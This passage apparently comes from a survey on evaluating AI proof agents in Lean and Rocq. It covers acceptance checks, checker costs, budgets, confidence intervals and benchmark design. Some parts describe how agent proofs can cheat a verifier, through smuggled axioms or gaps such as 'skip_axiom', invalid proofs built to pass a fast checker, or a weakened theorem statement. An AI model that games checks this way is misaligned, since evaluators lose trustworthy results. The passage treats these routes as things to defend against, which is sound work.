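The kernel can also contain errors. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let specially written code make the kernel accept any statement. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that ordinary Lean proofs could not trigger it, because Lean's normal front end checks what it sends to the kernel. However, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, got past both Lean's kernel and a week-old version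 of the independent checker nanoda, which had an unrelated bug.

### A sound acceptance check

The safest check starts from a copy of the project that the agent has never been able to edit.

1. **Fix the statement.** Before the run, the tester stores the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which concerns programs on the Ethereum blockchain, describes one way to do this. The project restates 758 of its results in a separate check, which fails to compile if anyone weakens the original.
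2. **Rebuild from clean sources.** The tester inserts the agent's proof into the trusted copy, deletes all compiled files and compiles again. The build should run in a sandbox, because compiling a Lean or Rocq file can execute code from it.
3. **List the axioms.** Lean's command `#print axioms` and Rocq's `Print Assumptions` follow the proof through every lemma it uses and report the axioms at the end. A gap shows up here too, since it counts as an axiom. The Ethereum project found that Lean's command can miss axioms that enter through certain imported data types, so it uses its own program to trace the dependencies.
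4. **Compare them with a list of permitted axioms.** In Lean these are normally the three standard ones. For Rocq, a sensible rule is to permit the axioms that the human proof uses, plus any others that the tester has examined and approved in advance. If the human proof itself depends on something like `skip_axiom`, the theorem does not belong in the test.
5. **Check the proof with another program.** Sending the compiled proof through the same kernel again can reveal a check that Lean skipped the first time, but not an error in the kernel. That takes an independently written checker.

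*h1* (2026) describes a Lean prover that follows much the same rules. It rechecks the theorem's statement in every round and lets the agent use `sorry` and compiled calculations while exploring. The final proof may contain neither and may use only the three standard axioms. A separate program, SafeVerify, enforces this by replaying the proof.

Lean's developers recommend Comparator, a tool that carries out most of these steps. According to its page, the tester supplies a trusted file that states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, and the agent supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the results to a plain format. It then checks that both files agree on the statement and everything the statement uses, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

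A tool like this would have rejected the proofs from `skip_axiom`, since that axiom would not be on the permitted list. The tester still has to write the right statement, import definitions with the intended meaning, and run the tool in a secure sandbox.

Comparator can also send the proof to other kernels. The Lean Language Reference recommends using several when someone may be trying to deceive the checker, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as such a case. The Collatz case shows why the checkers should also be up to date. Lean's Kernel Arena publicly tests independent checkers on proofs they should accept and faulty ones they should reject.

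### The cost of strict checking

Xin and colleagues compared three strict checkers on 1,000 real requests to their service AXLE. Each request paired a formal statement with a candidate proof, and each checker had a limit of ten minutes per request.

| Checker | Median time | Total time | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 2.6 hours | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 10.3 hours | 1 |
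| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 42.0 hours | 62 |

AXLE is faster mainly because it assumes that the kernel has already checked everything in Lean's memory, while the other two check it again. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately write an invalid proof that gets past AXLE.

Comparator and AXLE agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator reached a verdict, rejecting 880 and accepting 58. Only the 58 accepted proofs test whether AXLE accepts invalid proofs. With no errors among them, its true error rate on accepted proofs could still be as high as 5 percent.

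Judging by the same figures, a tester could save computing time by using a fast checker during the run and Comparator only for the proofs that the fast checker accepts. Here that would have meant 58 Comparator checks, or about an hour and a half at its median speed if run one after another.

### Valid proofs that strict rules reject

SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that AXLE and Comparator both accepted, all involving private helper lemmas. Lean includes the module name in a private lemma's internal name, so the same helper had different names in the two files that SafeVerify compared, and SafeVerify reported it as missing.

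In the sample of 1,000 requests, SafeVerify wrongly rejected seven of the 58 proofs that AXLE accepted, or 12 percent. An agent that often divides its proofs into private lemmas would lose more of its score than one that writes each proof in one piece, even if both proved the same theorems.

Rules based on the text of a file are especially likely to reject valid proofs. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems in Lean, requires an answer to contain every definition and statement from the original file, exactly as written and in the same order. This stops an agent from changing the problem, but it can also reject an answer that only reorders independent definitions.

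Another harness, which its developer describes in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), treats every compiler warning as an error and bans 19 words. Lean can issue warnings about harmless things such as an unused variable, so treating warnings as errors can reject a correct proof. In reply, Johan Commelin pointed the developer to Comparator, which examines the finished proof instead of its wording.

A benchmark that bans further imports or powerful automatic tactics can likewise reject proofs that the kernel has fully checked. A tester may have good reasons for such rules, such as testing an agent without automation, but the resulting pass rate applies only under those rules.

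Jason Rute, one of the Graph2Tac researchers, argued in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that a checker may reject a few valid proofs it cannot handle, but must never accept an invalid one. This is the right priority when someone claims to have solved a famous problem, because one false acceptance would be serious and the claimant can rewrite a rejected proof. In a benchmark, however, each wrong rejection lowers the agent's pass rate, and the agent may get no chance to revise.

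Lean's public leaderboard for difficult formalization problems requires a solution to be correct and pass Comparator, but not to be readable or reusable. A harness that also assesses style can record validity and style as separate verdicts. Evaluators can then measure the harness's false rejections by running the human proofs through the acceptance check and by having an expert examine a sample of the agent's proofs that compiled but failed the check.

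## Comparing agents: budgets, costs and sampling error

Pass rates can be a poor basis for ranking two agents even when every counted proof is valid. One agent may have had more computing time or a newer language model, or the sample of theorems may happen to suit it.

### Units of budget

Testers measure budgets in several units, and each unit leaves something out.

| Unit | What it tells a user | What it leaves out |
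|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long to wait for a proof | The number and speed of the processors |
| CPU time | How much processor work a proof takes | Graphics processors and language models on remote servers |
| Model calls or search steps | How useful each prediction is | How long each call takes |
| Number of samples | How many attempts to allow | How long each attempt is |
| Tokens | How much text the language model reads and writes | The size of the model and the work of the proof assistant |
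| Money | What a proof costs to buy | The waiting time |

The Graph2Tac study shows how the time limit can change a ranking. Its families of agents differ in speed by up to a factor of ten, and the nearest-neighbour agents are the fastest. The online nearest-neighbour agent proved more theorems at short limits, but Graph2Tac later overtook it. After ten minutes, the nearest-neighbour agent had proved 25.8 percent of the theorems and Graph2Tac 26.1 percent. Plotting the results against model calls instead of time gave a similar comparison of these two agents, but the choice of unit did matter for the study's slower language model.

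Agents can rank in opposite orders on cost and time. Afonso and colleagues ran three agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their 200 statements from C programs.

| Agent | Proved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | 86 | $0.68 | 609 seconds |
| ProofCoder, one tactic per edit | 111 | $0.52 | 747 seconds |
| ProofCoder, whole proofs | 113 | $0.35 | 895 seconds |

In Afonso and colleagues' comparison, the cheapest agent was also the slowest. They set the main limit at 200,000 non-cached tokens per statement, which leaves out text the model's provider has stored from earlier in the conversation. They rejected a limit on tool calls because it would favour agents that write more per call. Because an agent can reread a long conversation many times while using few non-cached tokens, they also capped total tokens at five million and time at thirty minutes.

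A limit on one resource can leave another almost unlimited. Sun and colleagues allowed their agent, ReCent-Prover, 20 language-model calls per theorem, to match the published set-up of Cobblestone. That limit does not cover the calls that built ReCent-Prover's search index or the use of CoqHammer, which the agent could run for 25 seconds at a time on up to 64 processor threads.

Reporting the pass rate at many limits avoids having to choose one. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 427 Lean problems about small programs each agent solved as the spending cap rose from $0 to $30 per problem. The paper's own agent solved 419 with the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. Codex solved few more problems once the cap passed about $5, so a higher budget would not have closed most of the gap between the two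 agents.

Average costs are harder to compare, because an agent that gives up early on hard problems looks cheap. Yao and colleagues therefore compare costs only on problems that both agents solved, which can leave very few. On a benchmark of whole software projects, their agent solved 23 of the 43 tasks, but Codex solved only one of those 23, so the cost comparison ignores the other 22. On the one task both solved, Codex cost $1.60 and their agent cost $3.60.

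### One CPU per agent, and fair combinations

In the Graph2Tac study, the operating system restricts each agent to one CPU with two hardware threads. Rocq, the neural network and any external theorem provers share that CPU, so an agent gains nothing by starting extra processes. The only exception is the GPU version of the language model. The limit matches what an ordinary Rocq user can run, but it puts CoqHammer at a disadvantage because CoqHammer was designed to run several provers in parallel. Blaauwbroek and colleagues acknowledge that their single-threaded test may understate CoqHammer's performance.

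They score combinations of agents by the same rule. If n agents share one CPU equally for t minutes, each gets t/n minutes, so the combination proves a theorem within t minutes only if at least one member proved it alone within t/n minutes. The following invented example has two agents and a ten-minute limit.

| Theorem | Agent A alone | Agent B alone | Proved by either in 10 minutes | Proved by the combination in 10 minutes |
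|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Fails | 4 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 8 minutes | Fails | Yes | No |
| 4 | Fails | 9 minutes | Yes | No |

Together the agents prove four theorems, but running both takes up to twenty minutes per theorem. With a limit of ten minutes per theorem, the combination proves two, fewer than agent B proves alone. Combining agents helps only if they prove different theorems quickly.

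The study's combined version of CoqHammer, for example, uses four external provers and a Rocq tactic called `best`. `best` and the prover Vampire alone reached the same pass rate sooner, because the other three provers used time and added almost nothing.

Dividing the time unequally between agents can work better than giving them equal shares. A user might give the fast nearest-neighbour agent one minute and Graph2Tac the other nine. But a tester who picks the division that works best on the test theorems has tuned the combination on the test data.

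Many papers combine the sets of theorems that different tools prove. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report that QEDCartographer proves 21.4 percent of CoqGym's test theorems, CoqHammer 23.7 percent, and the two together 31.8 percent. Each tool therefore proves some theorems that the other misses. The combined figure is the right one for someone willing to run both tools in full, but it does not establish that the pair would beat CoqHammer in the same total time.

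The problem grows with the number of members. Diva, an older system, combines 62 tools with different tactic predictors and proves 19.2 percent of the theorems. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues call it unfair to compare Diva with a tool that has a single predictor. If each member may search for ten minutes, a theorem that Diva fails to prove can take over ten hours of computation. Under the shared-CPU rule, a ten-minute limit would give each member less than ten seconds.

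### Scores that do not line up: the CoqGym comparisons

Blaauwbroek and colleagues also compared their results with those of older Rocq agents on CoqGym's test projects. Only seven of the 28 projects were in their dataset, and six of those were in Graph2Tac's training set, so they could compare Graph2Tac only on the remaining one, poltac. The online nearest-neighbour agent needs no training, so they could run it on five more.

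The table shows three of the six packages and the total for all six. ASTactic is the tactic predictor that Yang and Deng published with CoqGym, and TacTok and Diva extend it. Proverbot9001 is a separate neural system.

| Agent | Time per theorem | coquelicot | huffman | poltac | All six packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 10 minutes | 6.5% of 1,467 | 8.0% of 314 | 32.5% of 363 | 10.5% of 3,036 |
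| TacTok | 2 × 10 minutes | 6.8% of 1,467 | 8.9% of 314 | 30.9% of 363 | 11.0% of 3,036 |
| Diva | 64 × 10 minutes | 12.8% of 1,467 | 17.8% of 314 | 46.8% of 363 | 19.3% of 3,036 |
| CoqHammer, older test | 10 minutes | 18.6% of 1,467 | 23.6% of 314 | 79.6% of 363 | 27.2% of 3,036 |
| Proverbot9001 | No time limit | 10.7% of 1,743 | 22.5% of 316 | 57.6% of 309 | 19.4% of 3,299 |
| Nearest neighbour, online | 10 minutes | 23.4% of 1,743 | 16.9% of 314 | 73.5% of 309 | 28.4% of 3,400 |
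| Graph2Tac | 5 minutes | In training set | In training set | 86.4% of 309 | Not comparable |

Almost everything in this table varies from row to row. The studies used different versions of Rocq and of the packages, so even the number of theorems differs. Proverbot9001 stops at a certain search depth, so its result doesn't depend on the hardware, but its running time has no limit. ASTactic had two processor cores, while the nearest-neighbour agent had one. Blaauwbroek and colleagues count Diva as 64 runs of ten minutes, whereas Sanchez-Stern and colleagues count 62 tools.

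Every agent does far better on poltac than on the other two packages, so poltac has a large effect on overall success rates. It accounts for 12 percent of the theorems ASTactic was tested on but 37 percent of those it proved. Without poltac, ASTactic's overall success rate falls from 10.5 to 7.5 percent and the nearest-neighbour agent's from 28.4 to 23.9 percent.

The nearest-neighbour agent leads the older CoqHammer result by 1.2 points overall. With the older theorem counts and the same rate on each package, its total would rise to 29.7 percent. The change in the mix of theorems therefore affects the total by about as much as the gap between the two agents. On huffman, however, CoqHammer and Proverbot9001 both beat the nearest-neighbour agent.

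Some differences are too large for these mismatches to explain easily. The nearest-neighbour agent proved well over twice the share of theorems that ASTactic did, using half as many cores. Blaauwbroek and colleagues call the comparison informal and inconclusive, but they also argue indirectly that their agents beat the older neural ones. CoqHammer had outperformed those agents in earlier tests, and Graph2Tac and the nearest-neighbour agent outperformed CoqHammer in the new one. That argument assumes that rankings carry over between sets of packages, and the huffman results show that they may not.

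The denominator can also change within a single benchmark. The software behind several older tools cannot parse 1,379 of CoqGym's 12,161 test theorems. The original evaluations left these theorems out, while Sanchez-Stern and colleagues count them as failures. They give CoqHammer's pass rate as 26.6 percent in their abstract and 23.7 percent in their results, almost exactly the difference that leaving out the unparsed theorems would make.

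### RAIN: the same theorems for every agent

Comparing agents on the same theorems avoids most of these problems. Zhou and colleagues drew 100 theorems at random from CoqStoq's test set and compared their agent RAIN with several others on them. RAIN proved 91 of the 100 in a single run with the language model DeepSeek-v4-flash.

PALM, an earlier prover, has a language model write a proof and then repairs it with fixed rules. Zhou and colleagues adapted it to a newer version of Rocq and gave it the same language model as RAIN. The adapted PALM worked on 93 of the theorems and proved 61 (65.6 percent) with up to 40 attempts each. RAIN proved 84 of the same 93 (90.3 percent) with one attempt each. On 71 theorems from a different Rocq library, RAIN proved 68 with up to 30 minutes per theorem, and Cobblestone proved 38 with up to 90 minutes. In both comparisons the older agent was allowed more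 attempts or more time, so a shortage of either probably doesn't explain its lower score.

RAIN's advantage over general code agents is mostly its lower cost. In the following table, the success rates cover ten runs on each of the 100 theorems. The costs and times are averages per attempt on theorems that both agents proved at least once.

| Language model | Other agent | Success: RAIN / other | Cost: RAIN / other | Time: RAIN / other |
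|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Claude Code | 89.8% / 85.7% | $0.014 / $0.028 | 339 s / 448 s |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | OpenCode | 89.8% / 86.3% | $0.013 / $0.020 | 313 s / 353 s |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 36.7% / 24.2% | 2.4 / 5.1 million tokens | 453 s / 784 s |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 92.7% / 94.7% | $0.52 / $0.62 | 214 s / 210 s |

With DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN cost about half as much as Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, it cost 17 percent less than Codex, but Codex was slightly faster and more successful. RAIN's time includes indexing the project, which the researchers repeat for every attempt so that nothing carries over between runs. A user would need to index the project only once.

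The choice of language model affected cost much more than the choice of agent did. RAIN cost about 36 times as much per attempt with GPT-5.4 as with DeepSeek-v4-flash, and scored three points higher.

### Separating the method from the language model

When a new agent uses a newer language model than the agents it is compared with, the model may account for much of its lead. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, switching Claude Code from Qwen3.5-Flash to DeepSeek-v4-flash raised its success rate by 61.5 points. Switching from Claude Code to RAIN added 12.5 points with the weaker model and 4.1 with the stronger one.

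Zhou and colleagues also cite ReCent-Prover's published result on CoqStoq, 138 of 200 theorems (69 percent), which is 22 points below RAIN's 91 percent. These results do not show which method is better, because ReCent-Prover used an older model, o4-mini, and was tested on a different random sample. It also used fewer tokens, an average of 66,700 per theorem, excluding the construction of its index, compared with about 3 million for RAIN. RAIN's median was 403,000, so a few long runs account for much of its average.

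Sun and colleagues made a closer comparison by running ReCent-Prover with GPT-4, the model used in Cobblestone's published results, on 222 theorems that Cobblestone had already attempted. ReCent-Prover proved 114 and Cobblestone 93. This lead of less than ten percentage points is better evidence about the method than the 22-point gap.

Rerunning the old method with the new model helps separate the effect of the method from that of the model. AutoRocq originally proved 70 of the 200 statements from C programs with GPT-4.1. When Afonso and colleagues reran it, it proved 86 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 94 with GPT-6 Sol. ProofCoder proved 120 with GPT-6 Sol. That is 50 more than AutoRocq's published score, but AutoRocq's own score rose by 24 when it was rerun with the same model. Even that gain may not come entirely from the language model, because the rerun also gave AutoRocq a tool for undoing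 steps, which its original evaluation had not used.

### How much a score depends on the sample

Even a perfectly matched comparison depends on which theorems the tester happened to draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. For a pass rate p on N independent theorems, the standard error and the 95 percent confidence interval are

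standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error.

For a pass rate of 26.1 percent on 2,000 theorems, the standard error is 0.98 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either way. (Graph2Tac's actual interval is slightly wider because its score leaves out the sampled theorems from two packages.) For a pass rate of 90 percent on 100 theorems, the interval extends 5.9 points either way.

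The simple formula becomes unreliable when few theorems fail. For 90 successes out of 100, the more accurate Wilson interval runs from 82.6 to 94.5 percent, extending further below 90 percent than above it. For a perfect score, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, as though there were no uncertainty.

Running an agent again on the same theorems reduces only part of this uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over K runs divides the variance from prediction noise by K but does not change the variance from data noise.

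Running RAIN ten times on each theorem, rather than once, narrows the interval around its 89.8 percent by at most a quarter. A single run would give an interval of 5.9 points either way. Ten runs give at least 4.4, because there are still only 100 theorems and RAIN failed on six of them in every run. The 4.4 assumes that RAIN did equally well on each of the other 94, and any differences among them would widen the interval. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent theorems would wrongly give 1.9 points.

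Repeated runs are still useful for judging small changes to an agent. Zhou and colleagues ran the full version of RAIN ten times per theorem on the same 100 theorems in each of two experiments, with success rates of 89.8 and 90.9 percent. In the second experiment, a version without one of RAIN's feedback features scored 91.4 percent. The full system's success rate varied by 1.1 points between experiments, so a half-point difference is no reason to think that the feature lowers it.

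When researchers train an agent themselves, its performance can also vary between training runs. Blaauwbroek and colleagues trained each of their models only once and found training unstable. Another run might have produced a somewhat better or worse Graph2Tac, and the confidence interval does not account for that.

### Theorems from the same package

The simple formula assumes that theorems are independent, but an agent that proves one theorem from a package is more likely to prove the others.

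Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation r. It is 0 if theorems in a package are no more alike than theorems from different packages, and 1 if the agent always proves either all of a package or none of it. With m theorems from each package, the variance of the pass rate grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

The width of the interval is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Suppose the 2,000 theorems come from 20 packages, with 100 theorems each, and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and its square root is 2.44. The interval around 26.1 percent grows from 1.9 to about 4.7 points either way, as if the test had 336 independent theorems.

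The value of r can depend heavily on one unusual package. A rough estimate from the nearest-neighbour agent's results on the six CoqGym packages gives r between 0.10 and 0.15, but without poltac it is below 0.01. Six packages are far too few to tell which value is more typical of Rocq.

Miller gives a formula that calculates clustered standard errors directly from the results, without a separate estimate of r. On three tests of language models, the clustered errors were between 1.1 and 3 times the simple ones. The formula is unreliable with a handful of clusters and can't be used with a single package. Kan and colleagues' agent proved all 318 theorems of reglang, but that result alone doesn't show how much the agent's pass rate varies from project to project.

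Whether to apply the correction depends on what the tester wants to estimate. The simple interval is appropriate for the agent's pass rate on a fixed collection of packages, if the tester drew theorems at random from that collection. Estimating how the agent will do on a new package requires the wider, corrected interval.

### Paired tests

When two agents attempt the same theorems, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Both agents usually prove the easy theorems and fail on the hardest ones. Those theorems add to the uncertainty in each score but don't help determine which agent is better, so a paired test uses only the theorems that one agent proved and the other didn't.

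Let b be the number of theorems that only agent A proves, and c the number that only agent B proves. McNemar's test calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If the agents were equally good, z would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time.

Pairing results by theorem can change the conclusion. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, ReCent-Prover proved 138 of 200 theorems, and a version with simpler retrieval proved 130. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples of theorems, a difference this large would arise by chance about 39 percent of the time (p = 0.39). Both versions attempted the same theorems, and Sun and colleagues report p = 0.048. McNemar's test gives a value close to this if the versions disagreed on about 16 theorems, for example 12 against 4. This is still weak evidence, because it was one of five comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the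 chance that at least one gives a p-value just under 0.05 by luck.

A paired test needs the result for each theorem, but totals sometimes put a useful bound on the test statistic. RAIN proved 84 of the 93 theorems it shared with PALM, so PALM can have proved at most nine that RAIN missed. If PALM proved all nine, RAIN proved 32 that PALM missed, and z is 23 / √41, or 3.6. If PALM proved fewer of the nine, z would be larger. RAIN's lead is therefore too large to attribute to chance in the choice of theorems, as long as we treat them as independent.

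Pairing and repeated runs work especially well together. Wang finds that when both models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging over several runs removes most of the remaining noise. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect is about 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from general tests of language models and may not hold for proof agents.

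*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes paired and clustered comparisons from a table of individual results. The published Graph2Tac results are detailed enough for this, but readers cannot run a paired test when a paper gives only percentages.

Pairing does not remove the effect of projects, because a new method may help a lot in some projects and not at all in others. With the same limit of 512 search steps, QEDCartographer proved 271 CoqGym theorems that Proverbot9001 did not, and missed 87 that Proverbot9001 proved. McNemar's test, which treats the theorems as independent, gives z = 9.7. But the test set has only 26 projects, with an average of 468 theorems each. If the differences between the two tools had an intra-cluster correlation of just 0.05, the design effect would be about 24, and z would fall to roughly 2.

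## What the theorems of a finished library represent

A pass rate on a library is an average over the theorems its contributors chose to write down, and most of those are small. In four of the six Lean projects in the RLMEval benchmark, over 75 percent of the theorems are auxiliary lemmas, technical facts that the project's plan does not mention. An agent that proves 90 percent of such lemmas but only 10 percent of the main theorems would score 70 percent on a project with three auxiliary lemmas for every main theorem.

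### Testing only the main theorems

Poiroux and colleagues designed RLMEval to avoid this problem by testing only the 613 theorems that the projects' written plans, or blueprints, name. The human proofs of these theorems average 16.6 lines, compared with 6.6 for the auxiliary lemmas.

The best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 14.7 percent of the RLMEval theorems with the auxiliary lemmas and 8.8 percent without them. Its scores were generally lower in projects with longer proofs. It proved 75.6 percent of the competition problems in miniF2F, with a quarter as many attempts.

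| Project | Average human proof of a main theorem | Pass rate without auxiliary lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, exponent 3 | 8.8 lines | 25.0% |
| Testing lower bounds | 11.2 lines | 10.5% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 12.8 lines | 9.6% |
| Prime number theorem | 16.7 lines | 4.0% |
| PFR | 23.2 lines | 0.7% |
| Carleson | 27.0 lines | 2.7% |

Even among the main theorems, the models proved mostly the easy ones. Their successful proofs averaged between 2.5 and 6.0 lines, depending on the model.

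A blueprint is an imperfect guide to which theorems matter, because its authors decide how much detail to include. The blueprint for exponent 3 lists 84 percent of the project's theorems, so many of those it lists are probably small steps. That project supplies 14 percent of the benchmark's theorems but 21 of the 47 that the best model proved without auxiliary lemmas.

These scores are from 2025, and Poiroux and colleagues tested the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, not the one with 671 billion parameters. There seem to be no published RLMEval scores for the code agents of 2026, which would probably do much better.

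### Weighting the same results differently

A tester who keeps the small lemmas can give them less weight. If theorem i has weight w_i and verdict v_i (1 for a proof, 0 for a failure), then

weighted pass rate = (w_1 v_1 + … + w_N v_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N).

The ordinary pass rate gives every theorem the same weight. In the following invented library, agent A reliably proves small lemmas, while agent B misses some of them but proves the main theorem.

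| File | Theorems | Lines in each human proof | Proved by A | Proved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Tools | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Main | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

| Weighting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Every theorem counts equally | 80% | 70% |
| Theorems count in proportion to proof length | 40% | 83% |
| Every file counts equally | 56% | 78% |

Agent A wins under the first weighting and loses under the other two. The choice of weighting also affects published scores. RLMEval's score is 8.8 percent when each project counts equally, but the same 47 proofs give 7.7 percent when each theorem counts equally.

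No weighting is right for every purpose. File boundaries are partly a matter of taste, and proof length depends on the author's style. Kan and colleagues show an Iris proof that takes an expert five lines and took their agent 17 in its first correct version. Unequal weights also make a score less precise. By a standard approximation, a weighted test has the precision of one with

(w_1 + … + w_N)² / (w_1² + … + w_N²)

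equally weighted theorems. With weights by proof length, the ten theorems in the example count as about 3.5, because half of the total weight is on the main theorem.

Reporting separate pass rates for short and long proofs can reveal differences that an average hides. Kan and colleagues ran their agent with two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, on a file of 40 lemmas with short proofs. Both models proved all 40, so a test made up of such files would not have distinguished them. Elsewhere in the library, open models often failed to prove lemmas with proofs of more than about fifty lines, even after thirty retries, while Opus wrote correct proofs of over two hundred lines.

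### What a finished library has already done for the agent

By the time a theorem becomes a test item, the library's developers have done much of the work behind it. They have chosen definitions that make the proofs manageable, found a true statement, cut the argument into steps, and often placed each lemma shortly before the theorem that needs it. In the toy library, the proof of `length_nil` depends on `length_app`, the lemma directly before it, which someone had to realise was worth proving first.

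Dividing a proof into lemmas can raise an agent's pass rate without any change in the agent. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently and with no retries. It then proves the theorem with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the library's author has split the same proof into five lemmas of two steps each, the agent proves each lemma with probability 0.9², so its expected pass rate is 81 percent, although its chance of proving all five is still about 35 percent.

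Kan and colleagues saw something similar when they compared three Iris files in Rocq with the corresponding files in Lean. The Rocq version has 49 lemmas, and their agent proved 75.5 percent of them on the first attempt. The Lean version divides the same material into 72 smaller lemmas, of which the agent proved 90.3 percent on the first attempt. The average time per lemma fell from 149 to 97 seconds, but the total time was about two hours in both cases. The comparison does not isolate the effect of smaller lemmas, because the proof assistant also changed.

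Agents that have to find intermediate lemmas themselves rely on them heavily. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) counts 78 verification conditions as unique successes for its agent, and 69 of those proofs used at least one helper lemma that the agent had discovered. Helper lemmas probably matter more than usual in these 78 cases, since other methods had failed on them.

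A finished library also guarantees that its theorems are true, which is valuable in a benchmark. *MathlibLemma* tests models on 4,028 plausible lemmas that language models proposed as missing from Mathlib. The best single model proved about 19 percent, and all the tested models together proved 37 percent. The researchers audited a sample of the unproved statements and judged 78 percent mathematically sound. If that proportion holds for all the unproved statements, about 14 percent of the benchmark is unsound, and a perfect prover would score about 86 percent.

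### Aria and the complete regeneration of Iris

The strongest regeneration result so far comes from Aria, an agent that Kan and colleagues described in July 2026 and used to prove the whole Iris core. Aria combines Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, with a harness that checks its work. The researchers prescribe no proof strategy. Aria has no access to the network or version history, and it may retry each lemma up to thirty times, using Rocq's error messages.

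The harness blocks any edit that adds an import, an axiom or a command such as `Admitted`. After each turn, it checks that the target lemma is still present and unchanged. Retries continue the same conversation, so the agent can see what it has already tried.

| Development | Lemmas proved | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core (Rocq) | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
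| Rust's standard libraries (Rocq) | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang (Rocq) | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Part of Iris not yet ported to Lean | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Rust lemmas come from RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to prove that Rust's type system is safe even though the standard library contains code the compiler cannot check. These lemmas took an average of 706 seconds, about twice as long as those in the Iris core. The researchers chose reglang, a library about regular languages, because earlier language-model provers had done worse on it than on any other CoqStoq project.

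After Rocq accepts a proof, a separate agent revises it for style for at most two rounds. The proof that took Aria 17 lines came out almost as short as the expert's. This stage cannot raise the pass rate, but it makes the result more useful to people who maintain the library.

Aria proved every lemma tested in the Iris core modules, including the long and difficult ones, so its score is 100 percent however the lemmas are weighted. There is no sampling error within those modules, because the researchers tested every lemma whose human proof ends in `Qed`. The results are strong evidence that a current code agent can supply a missing proof in a finished Rocq development of this kind.

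Aria proved each lemma with the rest of the library's statements in place. It did not have to invent Iris's definitions or work out which 4,257 lemmas would lead to the main results. The tests also cover only a few developments, three of them closely related, so they give little evidence of how often the agent would fail in an unrelated project. A perfect score can't distinguish Aria from a better agent, so a tester would also have to compare retries, time and cost. On the 40 short lemmas, for example, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus's pass rate but took about seven times as long.

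It is also unclear how much Aria could copy from the human proofs of neighbouring lemmas. Kan and colleagues write in one place that they remove only the proof under test, and in another that the files lack "the target proofs". In their logs, Aria often began by finding a similar lemma and adapting its proof. If the neighbouring human proofs were also removed, it could adapt only proofs it had written itself.

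Kan and colleagues address prior exposure to the proofs only briefly. They first argue that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, apart from trivial one-line proofs. This makes verbatim recall unlikely, but not recall of proof ideas.

Their second argument rests on the 72 Lean lemmas, which had no existing Lean proofs. This again rules out verbatim recall, but the Rocq proofs of the same material were public, so the model may have been translating proofs in its training data. Kan and colleagues also do not say who wrote the 72 Lean statements. If the agent wrote them, someone would need to check that they state the same facts as the Rocq originals.

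### Filling gaps in live projects

Evaluators can remove the help of a finished library by testing agents on proofs that nobody has written yet. Lean users often write a theorem's statement or an outline of its proof first and mark the missing parts with `sorry`. As of January 2026, *SorryDB* contains 5,663 such gaps from 78 public projects. It tests several models on 1,000 of them, selected to favour recent gaps and a variety of projects.

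The best agent used Gemini 3 Flash with a tool for searching Mathlib and up to 16 rounds of feedback from Lean, and it filled 30.3 percent of the gaps. The same model filled 27.9 percent without the search tool and 20.5 percent with 32 independent attempts and no feedback. All the tested methods together filled 35.7 percent. Stronger models have come out since.

The main weakness of this test is that nobody knows the highest possible score. Some of the statements may be false or may still lack a hypothesis they need. The harness also rejects solutions that add imports or separate lemmas, so an agent can prove a helper fact inside its proof but cannot use parts of Mathlib that the file does not already import.

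An open gap is not necessarily harder than a library theorem. The researchers expect each gap to be a meaningful piece of work because a contributor chose to leave it open, but a list of standard Lean tactics filled 8.4 percent of them, and `trivial` alone filled 2.1 percent. A fifth of the sample comes from teaching materials, where an author may leave an easy gap as an exercise. The 562 gaps from formalisation projects were harder, so a separate score for those would be more informative for people who work on such projects.

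### Main theorems without their supporting lemmas

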